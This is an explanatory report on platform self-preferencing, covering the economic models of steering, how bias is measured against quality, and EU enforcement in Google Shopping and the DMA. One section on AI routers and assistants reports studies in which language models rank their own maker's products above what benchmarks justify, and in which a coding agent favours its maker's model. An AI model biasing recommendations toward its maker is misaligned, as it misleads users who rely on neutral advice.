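# Self-preferencing by platforms that compete on their own marketplace, and how to measure it against quality

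## What self-preferencing is and where it arises

Self-preferencing is when a platform treats the products it supplies itself (its own products) better than comparable products that other firms supply through it (third-party products). It can happen only on a hybrid platform, one that runs a marketplace and also sells in it. Amazon sells batteries under its Amazon Basics label next to those of outside sellers. Google runs a search engine and also offers flight, hotel and map services that compete with other websites for a place in its results. *Self-Preferencing by Platforms* (Kittaka, Sato and Zennyo, 2023), a review of the economics literature, adds app stores, game consoles and travel sites, and notes that economists also call hybrid platforms "dual-role platforms".

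The EU's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission found that Google Search does this. The term "self-preferencing" is broader than this rule, and regulators have applied it to rather different kinds of conduct since the 2017 Google Shopping decision. That decision set off much of the present concern but never used the term, as Prasad and Bowman (2025) point out in *What Constitutes Self-Preferencing and its Proliferation in Digital Markets?*

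### One cable above another

A shopping site might sell a charging cable under its own brand and also list a rival's cable, taking a commission when someone buys the rival's. When a buyer searches for "USB-C cable", the site shows its own cable first and the rival's second. Ranking is the order and prominence in which a platform shows offers, and this ranking helps the site's own product.

*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023) defines self-preferencing as better treatment of the platform's own offer "all else being equal". When a site lists its own cable above a rival's, whether that is self-preferencing depends on how the two cables compare. If the site's cable is cheaper and lasts longer, all else is not equal, and a shop with no brand of its own would also have listed it first.

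Supermarkets face the same choice when they decide where to shelve their own-label pasta. Peitz (2022) makes this comparison in *The Prohibition of Self-Preferencing in the DMA* and suggests that the difference online may be the size of some platforms and their power over users. A platform does not always gain by favouring itself, because it earns commission on a rival's sale and may lose buyers who end up with a poor product. Economists have modelled this trade-off.

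### The forms it takes

In the simplest form of self-preferencing, a platform ranks its own products or services above those of rivals. Shoppers click mostly on the first few results, and when Jürgensmeier and Skiera surveyed 300 British online shoppers, only 5.6% said that Amazon's ranking had no effect on their choices. Peitz likens the second and third pages of results to the dark corners of a shop. A platform can also favour itself before it ranks anything. A search engine first crawls the web (finds pages) and then indexes it (stores and organises them), so a rival site that the engine never crawls has no rank.

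A result's prominence and display can matter more than its rank. In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission objected that Google placed its own price-comparison results in a rich format at the top of the page, or in a reserved space at the side, and exempted them from the algorithm that ordered everything else. The highest-ranked rival comparison service appeared, on average, on page four. Comparing only positions in the ordinary list would have missed how Google treated its own service, which was not in that list.

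On some pages the platform picks a single default offer. When several sellers stock the same product, Amazon shows one product page with one seller behind the purchase button. Amazon calls this the Featured Offer, though most people call it the Buy Box, and Amazon is itself one of the sellers competing for it. Industry estimates cited by Jürgensmeier and Skiera give the seller in the box between 80% and nearly 90% of the product's sales, leaving little for the other sellers. A platform can also favour its own services this way. If sellers who pay for Amazon's warehousing and delivery win the box more often, Amazon may be favouring its own logistics over those of other carriers. Peitz leaves open whether the DMA's ban on favourable ranking covers this.

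When a platform favors itself through access to functions and data, it changes the products on the page rather than the page itself. Spotify and other developers complained that Apple made them use its payment system and pay a 30% commission, a cost that Apple's own music app does not bear in the same way. The European Commission objected in 2020 that Amazon used outside sellers' unpublished sales data to market its own goods. There is now a similar worry about makers of AI models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, argue that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the app developers who pay to build on their models, and could hold those developers back through price, speed or quality of service. Comparing ranks will not detect any of this. A rival's music app may really be more expensive because of the commission,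 so a ranking by price and quality would put it lower and look fair.

The last form is routing, in which the platform chooses one supplier and the user sees no list, as when someone orders a cable through a voice-controlled speaker. There is an innocent reason for this design, since Peitz observes that offering more than one choice at a time by voice is rather cumbersome. The DMA's definition of ranking still covers routing for the kinds of service the Act lists, because it applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated".

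Routing is the hardest form of self-preferencing for a user to notice. A buyer who suspects that a ranked list is biased can scroll down to find a cheaper product, and one who distrusts the default seller can look at the others. With routing, the user gets one result, usually an acceptable one, and never learns what the other candidates would have delivered or charged, even if the platform names the supplier it picked.

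### Favour and merit look the same

A platform's own product may rank first because the platform favours it or because it is better, and the page looks the same either way. The table below shows three invented cable listings as a buyer would see them. The last two columns describe two different shops with identical pages, and add the share of cables that fail within a year, which each shop knows from its returns but buyers don't know.

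| Position | Listing | Price | Stars | Failures, shop 1 | Failures, shop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's own cable | €8 | 4.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | Rival A | €8 | 4.5 | 6% | 2% |
| 3 | Rival B | €9 | 4.4 | 6% | 6% |

Shop 1 has ranked the cables correctly. Shop 2 has put its own cable above a better one at the same price, and for every hundred buyers who take the first result instead of the second, four more will have a broken cable within the year. In both shops, the shop's own cable comes first every time the search is run, so counting how often it comes first can't distinguish the two shops, even over a thousand searches.

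Counting across many products is no better. Suppose an investigator searches for 100 different goods and finds the shop's own product first in 60 searches. If the own product is the best offer in 60 of the 100, a neutral shop would produce the same total. If it is best in 40, the shop has favoured itself in at least 20 searches. If it is best in 75, the shop has ranked its own, better product below a rival's in at least 15, and a rule that pushed own products down would hurt buyers. Even if both totals are 60, the shop may have favoured itself, because they need not be the same 60 searches. It could have put its own product first in 20 searches where a rival's was better, and ranked it below a rival's in 20 where its own was best.

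Comparing a platform's share of first places with its share of the catalogue can wrongly suggest self-preferencing, because the platform chooses what to sell. Peitz notes that a platform is particularly inclined to launch its own products where it has a cost or quality advantage over outside sellers. Such products would win more than their share of first places even under a neutral ranking, so a platform that supplies a tenth of the goods and holds six-tenths of the first places may not be favouring its own products.

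Public suspicion can't replace measurement either. In Jürgensmeier and Skiera's survey, 78% of respondents thought that Amazon ranks a product higher when Amazon supplies it. The median respondent also guessed that Amazon supplies 61% of the products on its British site, but the real figure was about a quarter. The news site The Markup reported in 2021 that Amazon's own brands often took the top spot, but Jürgensmeier and Skiera criticize the report for leaving out price and other features that might have justified the ranking.

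The investigator is looking for bias, the part of the advantage a platform gives its own product in ranking or routing that quality and price do not explain. Finding it requires a measure of quality that is independent of the platform's ranking, such as the failure rate in the cable example. Real cases are messier, partly because buyers differ. If some care a great deal about next-day delivery and others don't care at all, no single order is right for everyone, and Peitz thinks it then becomes difficult to say when a recommendation crosses the line.

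A deeper problem is that the platform can itself confer quality. Amazon might well show that buyers prefer goods it stores and ships, but this is partly a preference for a service Amazon sells, so it is unclear whether it justifies giving those goods the Buy Box. In 2022 Amazon offered the European Commission a commitment to stop using its Prime delivery label as a criterion for the box, which suggests that both sides saw the problem. Before testing for self-preferencing, Jürgensmeier and Skiera separate features that may legitimately influence a recommendation, such as price and reviews, from those that may not, above all the fact that the platform is the seller. Deciding which group a label like Prime belongs in requires a judgement that statistics cannot provide.

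### AI model routers and AI assistants

An AI model router is software that decides which AI model answers each query, so that simple questions need not go to the most expensive model. Microsoft's router, itself a trained language model, chooses among 28 models in its latest documented version, 18 of them from OpenAI and the rest from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI. None is Microsoft's own, but Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and the router considers only OpenAI's models when a customer's software agent uses Microsoft's agent tools. The DMA's ban covers products that a gatekeeper offers itself or through a firm it controls, so an investment short of control may fall outside the ban while still giving the investor a reason to favor that firm's products.

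Cursor, a code editor, is a clearer case. Its Auto mode chooses a model for each request, and a company reply in the forum thread *Is auto the same as composer?* lists Claude, Gemini and Cursor's own model, Composer, as possible choices. Cursor does not publish the exact routing algorithm, according to a reply in the thread *Hello Guys*, and the model can change from step to step within a session. In a third thread, *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, a user inferred from the speed of an answer that Composer had produced it. The company replied that speed did not prove this and that staff would have to check the logs. Other firms disclose more. GitHub's Copilot coding tool has a similar mode, and chat users can see the model's name by hovering over the reply, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*. Microsoft's router returns the name with each response.

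Cursor's *Available models* states that Auto bills at the list price of whichever model it picks, and that third-party models carry an additional Cursor charge. A router that weighed cost to the user would therefore lean towards Composer because of a charge that Cursor set. That charge may cover real costs, and Composer may well be the best value for many requests. These documents don't show that Auto is biased, but they do show that Cursor chooses among models that include its own, in a setting where users could hardly tell if the choice were biased.

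An AI assistant is a conversational or acting AI system that recommends or chooses products for its user. It can rank hotels when a user asks for suggestions, or route the user to one when asked to book. Self-preferencing can arise when the assistant's maker also sells one of the products it could recommend, such as an AI model. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked AI models to rank AI companies' products and found that they placed their own maker's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores would justify. Assistants that act for users raise the same question, but users see less of how the choice is made. *The Quiet Bundling* (2026), a newsletter post, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept making Claude the chairman when it assembled a council of AI models. This was a passing observation, not a test, but few people read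 all the code such an agent writes, so a choice like this can go unnoticed for a long time. Such a preference could come from the model's training text without anyone at the company intending it, and the effect on the user would be the same.

### The order of an investigation

An investigator should start with the platform's incentive, comparing what it earns when a user chooses its own product with what it earns when the user chooses a rival's. If the platform earns more from the rival's sale, the investigator should recheck the data behind any later finding of bias. The next step is to identify the legal test, which determines what the investigator has to prove, including which products count as similar and whether the case requires showing harm to competition.

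The next step is to choose a quality measure. This must be done before seeing the results, because with enough measures to choose from, one can make almost any ranking look biased or fair. Only then does it make sense to run a statistical test. One option, conditioning on observables, compares the ranks of own and third-party products that have the same recorded features. The other, an outcome-based test, compares how own and third-party products sell when the platform ranks them equally. Jürgensmeier and Skiera use a similar five-step procedure, in which the estimate is the fifth step.

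Records alone often can't rule out that some unrecorded difference explains the gap. An experiment, such as swapping the two cables for a random half of buyers, can remove much of this doubt, but it usually requires the platform's cooperation or a regulator's order. An investigator needs to know which form the favouritism takes before choosing a remedy, because reordering a list does not help a rival whose problem is a 30% commission.

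## Working out whether a platform gains from favouring itself, and who loses

A shop earns a commission when a customer buys a rival's cable through it, and a margin when the customer buys the shop's own cable. The margin is the price minus what it costs the shop to buy, store and deliver the cable. In *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, a survey of economic models of online marketplaces, Etro (2023) writes a hybrid platform's profit as the sum of its commissions and margins. Steering, which means using ranking or routing to move buyers towards the platform's own products, increases income from margins and reduces income from commissions. It is profitable only if the margin exceeds the commission by enough to cover the other costs of steering.

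### The margin at which steering pays

The shop that ranked its own cable above a better one sells both for €8. In a year, 6% of its own cables fail, against 2% of the rival's. *Online trade platforms*, by Bedre-Defolie and Anderson, gives 15% as a common commission rate on Amazon. At that rate, the shop would earn €1.20 on each rival cable, or €120 if a hundred shoppers see the rival's cable first and all buy it.

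Suppose the shop now puts its own cable first, and 80 shoppers buy it, 15 scroll down and buy the rival's, and 5 buy nothing. The 15 still bring in €18 of commission, so the shop needs €102 from the 80 sales of its own cable to earn as much as before. That takes a margin of about €1.28 per cable, 8 cents more than the commission.

The shop may also lose customers later. Of the 80 people who buy its own cable, an average of 3.2 more will have a broken one within the year than if they had bought the rival's. If one in four of those people stops using the shop, and each would have brought it €40 of profit in later years, steering costs a further €32. To gain from steering, the shop now needs a margin of about €1.68, 48 cents more than the commission. With a margin between €1.28 and €1.68, steering raises this year's profit but lowers total profit once later years are included.

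As a formula, steering pays when

own margin > (commission × share of shoppers who no longer buy the rival's product + future profit lost per shopper) ÷ share of shoppers who buy the own product.

In the example, that is (€1.20 × 0.85 + €0.32) ÷ 0.80, or €1.675.

A high commission makes steering less attractive, because the platform gives up more on each sale it diverts. At the 30% that Spotify complained about, the shop would need a margin of €2.95 on an €8 cable. Sellers often pay for advertising and warehousing as well. In 2018, Amazon's outside sellers paid 24.8% of their sales revenue in fees, according to Shelegia and Hervas-Drane's *Retailer-led Marketplaces*. Some of those fees cover services that cost Amazon money to provide, so only the profit on the fees belongs in the calculation.

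### When a platform has nothing to gain

A platform also chooses its commission, and in a simple market this removes the reason to steer buyers to its own products. Suppose many sellers offer the same cable, which costs each of them €6 to make and deliver. Competition pushes the price down until sellers only cover their costs. With a 25% commission, that price is €8, and the platform receives €2 of it. If the platform sold the cable itself at the same cost and price, it would also earn €2.

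According to the one monopoly profit theorem, a platform that can already collect all the available profit through its commission gains from selling the cable itself only if it can supply the cable at a lower cost than other sellers. Etro shows that the platform would then also charge buyers less.

Etro then lists the conditions under which the theorem fails. A platform usually sets one commission for a wide category, so it may earn too little on some products and do better by selling those itself. Buyers may also find a product on the platform and then buy it from the seller's own site, which gives the platform a reason to hide that seller.

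Inattentive buyers are another reason. Etro describes a version of Hervas-Drane and Shelegia's model in which some buyers look only at the product the platform recommends and the rest compare prices. Suppose the cable costs €6 to supply, nobody will pay more than €12, the commission is 15% and half the buyers are inattentive. The platform recommends its own cable to the inattentive half at €12. The outside seller serves the other half at €9.73, the highest price at which the platform gains nothing by undercutting it to sell to everyone. If only a fifth of buyers were inattentive, the seller would have to charge €8.18.

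Steering weakens competition between the platform and the seller, so even attentive buyers pay more, as Hervas-Drane and Shelegia argue in the 2025 version of *Retailer-Led Marketplaces*. The seller can gain from this too, so a lack of complaints from sellers doesn't show that buyers are unharmed.

### Biased advice, on price and on quality

De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, study how sellers change their offers once a platform starts steering buyers. They model two sellers with different products, and buyers who differ in which product they prefer and how strongly. Some buyers compare the offers themselves, and the others follow the advice of a platform that owns one of the sellers. The platform sends some of the buyers who follow its advice to its own seller even though the rival's product would suit them slightly better.

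If the sellers compete on price, buyers lose. The platform's seller has less reason to keep its price low because some of its customers are guaranteed, while the rival has to cut its price to keep the rest. Suppose each seller would charge €3 above cost without steering, half the buyers follow the platform's advice, and the platform misdirects one in five of those followers. Under De Cornière and Taylor's equations, the platform's seller then charges €3.20 above cost and the rival €2.80, so the platform now recommends the more expensive product. The average buyer is a little under 5 cents worse off, mostly from ending up with a less suitable product. The rival's profit falls, but the two sellers' combined profit rises by about a cent per buyer, so the rival could not profitably pay the platform to stop.

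Steering can have a different effect when firms compete on quality instead of price. Suppose a platform favours one of two free websites funded by advertising. Good writers cost the same whether a thousand or a million people read them, so the favoured site has more reason to hire them, and its rival has less. Readers may then be better off than without steering, provided that quality is cheap to improve and readers' tastes do not differ much. De Cornière and Taylor call the quality case "congruence" and the price case "conflict", because a seller competing on price gives buyers a better deal by earning less on each of them.

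The distinction also affects the remedy. Under conflict, buyers gain if a regulator makes the platform give objective advice, whereas under congruence this can hurt them. A rule that the platform must send half its followers to each seller fails in both cases. In a case decided in 2016, the British map site Streetmap argued for a similar rule, under which Google would pick at random which map to show. The High Court worried that such rules would stop a search engine from favouring a much better service.

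These results come from a model with two sellers and simple cost curves. An investigator can still use the distinction by asking whether the platform's product competes mainly on price or on quality whose cost does not rise with the number of users.

### A market that has stopped growing

Phone makers accused of holding back other firms' apps can respond that good apps sell phones. *Self-Preferencing in Markets with Vertically Integrated Gatekeeper Platforms* (Padilla, Perkins and Piccolo, 2022) examines when this defence fails. Spotify funded part of the research.

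In one model, a company sells a phone over two periods. Suppose there are 100 potential buyers, who value the phone in each period at amounts spread evenly between zero and €1,000. Outside developers supply an app worth €250 per period to each buyer, and competition between them drives its price to zero. In the second period, the phone maker can shut those developers out and sell its own app, which buyers value at 90% as much, or €225.

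If people value the phone as much in the second period as in the first, 50 of the 100 already own one when the second period begins. The maker can charge each of them €225 for the app, or €11,250 in total. It loses about €920 on sales to new buyers, who find the phone less attractive with the worse app. Shutting out the developers is therefore profitable unless the maker's own app costs more than about €10,300 to develop. If the phone's value were going to triple, more people would wait to buy and only 36 would own one at the start of the second period, so the maker would have fewer captive owners to charge and more new buyers to attract.

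Buyers expect the phone maker to shut developers out later, so in the example it has to cut its first-period price from €1,125 to about €888. Over both periods, it earns about €1,550 less than if it could credibly promise never to do so. It can't, because breaking the promise would be profitable once people own the phone. Padilla and colleagues point to Steve Jobs, who said at the App Store's launch in 2008 that Apple did not intend to profit from it, though Apple now earns considerable revenue from the store.

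Each phone buyer loses only €12.50 in this example because the maker's app is nearly as good as the outside one. If buyers valued it at 60% of the outside app, shutting out the developers would still be profitable before development costs, and each buyer would lose €50. The model leaves out commissions, but Padilla and colleagues acknowledge that a phone maker that earns fees from outside apps has less reason to exclude them, just as the cable shop hesitates to give up its 15%.

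### Raising the commission instead

As with the music apps, a commission can favour a platform's own product without any change to how the platform ranks products. Suppose a rival's cable costs €6 to supply and the shop sells its own for €7.20. With a 15% commission, the rival breaks even at €7.06 and can undercut the shop. If the shop raises the commission to 20%, the rival must charge at least €7.50 to break even, and a ranking by price puts the shop's cable first.

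In *Hybrid Platform Model*, Anderson and Bedre-Defolie study a platform that charges a percentage fee and may also sell its own product. Outside sellers join as long as they can cover their costs. Anderson and Bedre-Defolie find that the platform sets a higher fee when its own product is better or cheaper, which lowers consumer surplus, the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Buyers as a whole can therefore lose when the platform improves its product, and they conclude that banning platforms from selling in their own marketplaces would benefit buyers.

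Etro also models a marketplace that sellers are free to join, and finds that the commission can be higher or lower when the platform sells its own products. A platform that drives sellers away loses their commissions, so it may lower its rate to bring some back. With simple demand curves, a hybrid platform charges a lower commission than a pure marketplace if buyers of its own products are less sensitive to price, and a higher one if they are more sensitive. Etro disclosed that he was consulting for Amazon at the time. The two results rest on different assumptions about demand, so they do not contradict each other. An investigator can check how the commission changed in categories where the platform launched its own products.

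### Why a ban has no uniform effect

If a platform that may not steer buyers can still raise its commission, a ban on steering may not help them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) work out when a ban does help in *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms*. In their model, another third-party seller makes a buyer more likely to find something suitable, but also takes some sales from the platform's own products, on which it earns more. Sellers ignore this loss when they decide whether to join, so more may join than the platform wants. The platform can discourage them with a higher commission, but that raises prices and reduces its sales. It earns more by leaving the commission at its most profitable level and showing some sellers less often.

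Under a ban, the platform has to show every seller that joins, and the commission is its only tool, so it raises the rate and buyers pay higher prices. The effect on the number of sellers depends on how much the platform has to protect.

| Size of the platform's own range | What it does without a ban | What changes under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | Does not steer | Nothing |
| Small | Hides some sellers | Commission rises a little, and buyers see more sellers |
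| Large | Hides many sellers | Commission rises sharply, and buyers see fewer sellers than before |
| So large that it wants no outside sellers | Keeps them all out | Nothing |

In the "small" row, buyers may gain enough from the wider choice to make up for the higher prices. In the "large" row, they lose on both choice and price. This pattern is typical when a platform would show too few outside sellers if left to itself. Hu and colleagues find that a ban can also do harm where the platform's own range is small, if the platform already shows too many sellers whose products earn it high commissions and do little for buyers.

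The model favours steering by assuming that the platform's own products cost no more to supply than the sellers' and carry no commission. They are therefore cheaper, and no buyer ends up with a worse cable at the same price. The model shows how a ban can backfire through the commission, but we can learn little from it about a platform that pushes inferior products.

Hu and colleagues also find that a flat fee to join works better than steering. Suppose each seller spends €1,000 preparing to join, 150 sellers join and the platform shows only 100. The 50 hidden sellers have wasted €50,000. If the platform instead charged €500 to join, only 100 sellers would find it worthwhile, and the platform would collect the €50,000. Hu and colleagues suspect that platforms still steer because of practical or contractual obstacles to such fees.

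Decarolis and Li (2026), in *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, model a gatekeeper that degrades its rivals' services, and apply the model to an antitrust case against Google. They find that this conduct can raise or lower total welfare, and that a remedy aimed at only buyers or only sellers can lower it.

### The supermarket argument

Supermarkets put their own-label pasta next to the famous brands, and few people want to ban this. Defenders of hybrid platforms say that online own brands have the same benefit, because they make sellers charge less.

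The argument is strongest where one seller faces little competition. Suppose a cable costs €6 to supply and a 1% price rise cuts sales by about 4%. By Etro's formulas, the platform's most profitable commission is 25%, and a lone seller would charge €10.67, because both the seller and the platform add a mark-up. If the platform sold an identical cable itself, its most profitable price would be €8, a quarter less for buyers. It would sell about 316 cables for every 100 the seller would have sold, and earn about €632 instead of €267 in commission.

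The platform need not make many sales, because the seller has to cut its price towards €8 to keep any customers. *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) builds on this effect and finds that banning the dual role can hurt buyers even when the platform copies sellers' products and favours its own. Anderson and Bedre-Defolie reach the opposite conclusion because in their model the platform's product leads to higher fees for outside sellers, while in Hagiu and colleagues' model the pressure on sellers' prices matters most.

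Some evidence of this pressure comes from a study by Crawford and colleagues, reported by Etro, which used Amazon's own sales records for home and kitchen goods in Germany from 2016 to 2021. After Amazon started selling a product, outside sellers' prices fell slightly and their revenue hardly changed. Small sellers that had previously launched new products introduced fewer afterwards, but the drop was larger when another big seller arrived. The study measures the effects of Amazon entering a market, not of Amazon ranking itself first.

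That is also the main reply to the supermarket argument, which defends selling an own brand but not steering buyers towards it. Steering can even undo the benefit, because a seller that cuts its price wins few extra customers if the platform hides its cheaper cable on page three. Hagiu and colleagues themselves find that, in the most realistic cases, rules against copying and self-preferencing do better than a ban on the dual role. Padilla and colleagues also accept the supermarket comparison, but still think regulators may want to place a special responsibility on gatekeepers.

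Another defence, made by Dryden, Khodjamirian and Padilla in *The Simple Economics of Hybrid Marketplaces* (2020), is that a marketplace has no incentive to marginalise its sellers because it earns more when shoppers find a wide choice at low prices. Padilla's later model of the phone maker shows how such an incentive can arise once growth slows. Competition between platforms may also restrain them, though less so where buyers have no good alternative. Li, Li and Luo (2026), in *Hybrid Platform Competition*, find that competing platforms add their own products mainly to attract buyers.

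Subscriptions can also align a platform's interests with its users'. Etro shows that if users pay to join, the platform gains from anything that makes membership more valuable, and it passes some of its commission income back through a lower fee. This works only if users notice the quality of what they get and there is a fee to lower, and many platforms are already free. Bisceglia and Tirole (2024), in *Fair Gatekeeping in Digital Ecosystems*, explain platform fees largely by the fact that prices cannot fall below zero.

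The think tank ITIF defends platforms on investment grounds in *No, Digital Platforms Competing With Third-Party Services Is Not Anticompetitive* (2026), arguing that Apple would have less reason to maintain its privacy and security features if developers could use its system without paying commissions or following its rules. This may justify a commission, but it doesn't explain why Apple's music app should rank above a better one.

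### Facts to collect

Kittaka and colleagues conclude from their review that the effect on buyers depends on the form of self-preferencing and on the market, so regulators have to gather the facts case by case. To work out whether a platform gains from steering buyers to its own product, an investigator needs to compare its margin on that product, after storage, delivery and returns, with its total profit on a rival's sale from commission, advertising and services. Company-wide averages can mislead, because a platform may gain from steering buyers to its own cables but lose from doing so with books. The same comparison works for an AI model router, with the amount the operator keeps on a rival's model in place of the commission.

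The platform must also be able to steer buyers towards its own products. The best evidence is how buyers responded when the order of listings changed in the past, including how many switched to the platform's product, how many looked for the rival's and how many bought nothing. Comparing past commissions with the dates on which the platform launched its own products shows whether it might be favouring itself through fees.

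The investigator should also find out how many users also shop elsewhere, how hard it is for them to leave, and whether they can tell that they received a poor product. A buyer notices a broken cable, but may never learn that a hotel across the street was cheaper.

A platform can also accept a loss now to weaken a rival in the long run. Motta (2022), in *Self-preferencing and foreclosure in digital markets*, interprets self-preferencing as a way to shut rivals out of related markets. A one-year calculation of gains and losses can miss this motive, so the investigator should also ask whether rivals need the platform's customers to survive.

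Some of these numbers will be missing, but if only one is, the formula can be used to find its break-even value. Suppose the cable shop's margin is €1.50 and nobody knows how many customers it loses by steering. Steering earns it €18 more this year for every hundred shoppers. If each customer is worth €40 in future profit, the shop would have to lose more than about one customer for every 220 shoppers for steering to be unprofitable. It should be able to tell from its records of returns and repeat purchases whether it loses that many.

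## Finding out what the law requires to be proved

A cable shop that earns more by steering buyers to its own cable has a motive to do so, but having a motive isn't illegal. An investigator must prove more than that, and how much more depends on the law. A US court would want evidence that the steering harmed competition, and would consider the defense that the shop's own cable was better. The European Commission, when enforcing the Digital Markets Act (DMA) against a gatekeeper, needs no evidence of harm and may never have to decide whose cable is better.

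### Google Shopping: unequal treatment and its effects

EU competition law lets a company dominate a market but forbids it to abuse that position. *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Google Shopping case, describes abuse as hindering competition by means other than "competition on the merits". Competing on the merits means winning customers with a better or cheaper product.

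The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in 13 countries. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment on Google's appeal, *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024), the Commission objected that Google did not apply the same relevance criteria and the same promotion to rival services. It did not object to the criteria themselves, or to Google promoting results that it thought relevant. The Commission therefore didn't have to prove that any rival was better than Google, and it needed no equivalent of the cable failure rates.

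The Commission did have to show effects. Users mostly click on the first three to five results, so position determines traffic. Traffic from Google to almost all the rival services had fallen over a long period in each of the 13 countries, while traffic to Google's own service had risen. The lost visits made up a large share of the rivals' traffic, and the rivals could not effectively replace them through apps, social networks or other search engines. The Commission concluded from this that rivals might close, that innovation might suffer and that consumers might find it harder to reach the most relevant services.

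The step about replacing traffic is easy to overlook. Suppose a comparison site gets 100,000 visits a month, 60,000 of them from Google, and a demotion cuts the visits from Google to 15,000. The site has lost 45% of its visits. If it could cheaply win back 40,000 of them through its own app, the lasting loss would be 5%, and the case for harm would be weak. An investigator therefore needs evidence of both how many visits the site lost and how many it could replace.

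The Commission only had to show potential effects, so it didn't have to wait for rivals to go out of business. It had also argued that the extra income from price comparison strengthened Google's general search engine. In 2021, the General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, annulled that part of the decision because the Commission hadn't proved even a potential effect on the general search market.

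Google appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. According to the law firm Hammarskiöld (2024), Google argued among other things that the Commission should have examined whether the conduct could drive out competitors as efficient as Google. This would have made the rivals' merits part of the Commission's case. The Court dismissed the appeal, so the losses of less efficient rivals can also count.

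The Court also stated that there is no general rule that a dominant company departs from competition on the merits whenever it treats its own products better. Google had done so because of the characteristics of the market and the specific facts. *The implications of the GoogleShopping judgement*, by the law firm ADVANT Beiten, emphasizes that Google promoted its own results and systematically demoted competitors at the same time. An investigator therefore can't simply cite the case as a ban on self-preferencing. A shop that puts its own cable first but leaves its rivals in their normal order has done the first of these things and not the second.

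A company can raise quality as a defence. Google argued that the Commission had condemned improvements to its product, that the design was objectively necessary, and that gains for consumers offset any restriction of competition. The Commission rejected these arguments on the facts, but other companies can still raise the defence, and must supply the evidence for it.

### The DMA's rule and its three-part test

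The Google Shopping case took nearly 14 years, from the opening of proceedings in November 2010 to the final judgment. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) offers a shorter route. Article 6(5) bans gatekeepers from favouring their own products and services in ranking and in related crawling and indexing, and requires them to apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" to their ranking.

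On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Alphabet, Google's parent company, €460 million for breaching this article since March 2024. It fined Google a further €430 million the same day for restricting app developers on Google Play (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The search decision came 28 months after the Commission opened its investigation. The law firm Houthoff's *Google fined* (2026) attributes the speed partly to a lower burden of proof. The Commission had already designated Alphabet as a gatekeeper, so it didn't need to prove a dominant position or an abuse.

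PPC Land, a trade news site for search advertisers, has given a detailed account of the 153-page decision. By that account, the Commission has to establish that:

- Alphabet offers a service distinct from its search engine, and shows it in or beside the search results;
- third parties offer similar services that also appear there;
- Alphabet treats its own service more favourably.

The Commission found this true of nine services: shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, Google Maps, translation, sports results and games.

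### When a search result becomes a separate service

Most of the legal argument was about whether features such as Google's box of hotel offers were separate services. If the box is only a way of showing search results, Google has no separate product to favour. EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. The Commission reasoned that a box on the results page becomes a distinct service when its purpose goes beyond that kind of search.

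For searches that may lead to a purchase, the Commission's test was whether users can filter and compare competing offers on price and other commercial terms on the results page itself, with a view to a transaction. Google's hotel box shows a map with pins and up to four offers, and users can choose dates, the number of guests and features such as a central location. For other searches, the test was whether users can do something on the page unrelated to searching the internet, such as playing solitaire or translating a phrase.

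A box can also count as a separate service because of where its content comes from. Google fills its sports results mainly with data licensed from a specific group of suppliers, and it writes the games itself. In the Commission's view, neither is the output of a search engine, because the content doesn't come from searching websites at large.

Alphabet replied that the DMA lets search results take any format, including direct answers, and that no search engine shows results from all websites for a given query. It also argued that a box is a separate service only if people use it for a different purpose, which the Commission would have to show with evidence about users. The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but it judged the box's purpose by what the box can do and did not use surveys.

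The DMA's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law and explain its aims, give some support to Alphabet's argument about users. The version published by the Council of the European Union describes groups of specialised results that "certain end users" consider or use as a service distinct from the search engine. That wording could matter in an appeal, and an investigator could reduce the risk by collecting some evidence of how people use a box, even though the Commission thought it unnecessary.

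### Similar rivals and unequal prominence

Competition lawyers usually ask whether customers would switch between products. Alphabet wanted the same test here, so that a rival service would count as similar only if users saw it as an alternative. The Commission rejected this and compared the services' tasks and functions. A French sports site such as lequipe.fr can therefore be similar to Google's sports box without any estimate of how many people would switch between them.

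The Commission then compared how Google displays its own services and competing ones. The DMA's definition of ranking covers all forms of relative prominence, and the Commission looked at how often each service appears, how much information it shows, whether it has pictures or a featured box, and what users can do with it. Google's shopping box leads to a preview page with prices, ratings, delivery costs and return policies, and the results page has a Products tab. An individual comparison site can get an enhanced box, but no tab of its own. Directions buttons on a hotel or restaurant page open Google Maps, while competing lodging and places services have no comparable link to their own maps.

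An investigator could make the same comparison with a count. Suppose that in 200 hotel searches, Google's hotel box appears 180 times, always with a map and prices, while the most visible rival appears 120 times, 40 of them with prices and none with a map. The investigator could then show a difference in treatment without rating either service. Google could still reply that the rival was less relevant to some of the searches, so the investigator should choose searches for which both services have suitable offers.

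The Commission also does not regard treatment as equal if a third party must become Alphabet's business partner to get equal prominence and Alphabet cannot justify that condition. Such a condition turns a competitor into a supplier of Google's service. In the cable shop, this would be like offering the rival the top shelf only if it agrees to sell its cables under the shop's brand.

### Why the Commission did not investigate harm

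Alphabet objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm to specialised search services, their suppliers or users. The Commission answered that it did not need such evidence. Recital 11 says the DMA aims to keep markets open and fair "independently from the actual, potential or presumed effects" of a gatekeeper's conduct on competition. The law requires the Commission to consider the gravity, duration and recurrence of a breach when it sets a fine, but does not list effects. The Commission added that lower prominence may in itself be bad for a third party that users would otherwise have seen.

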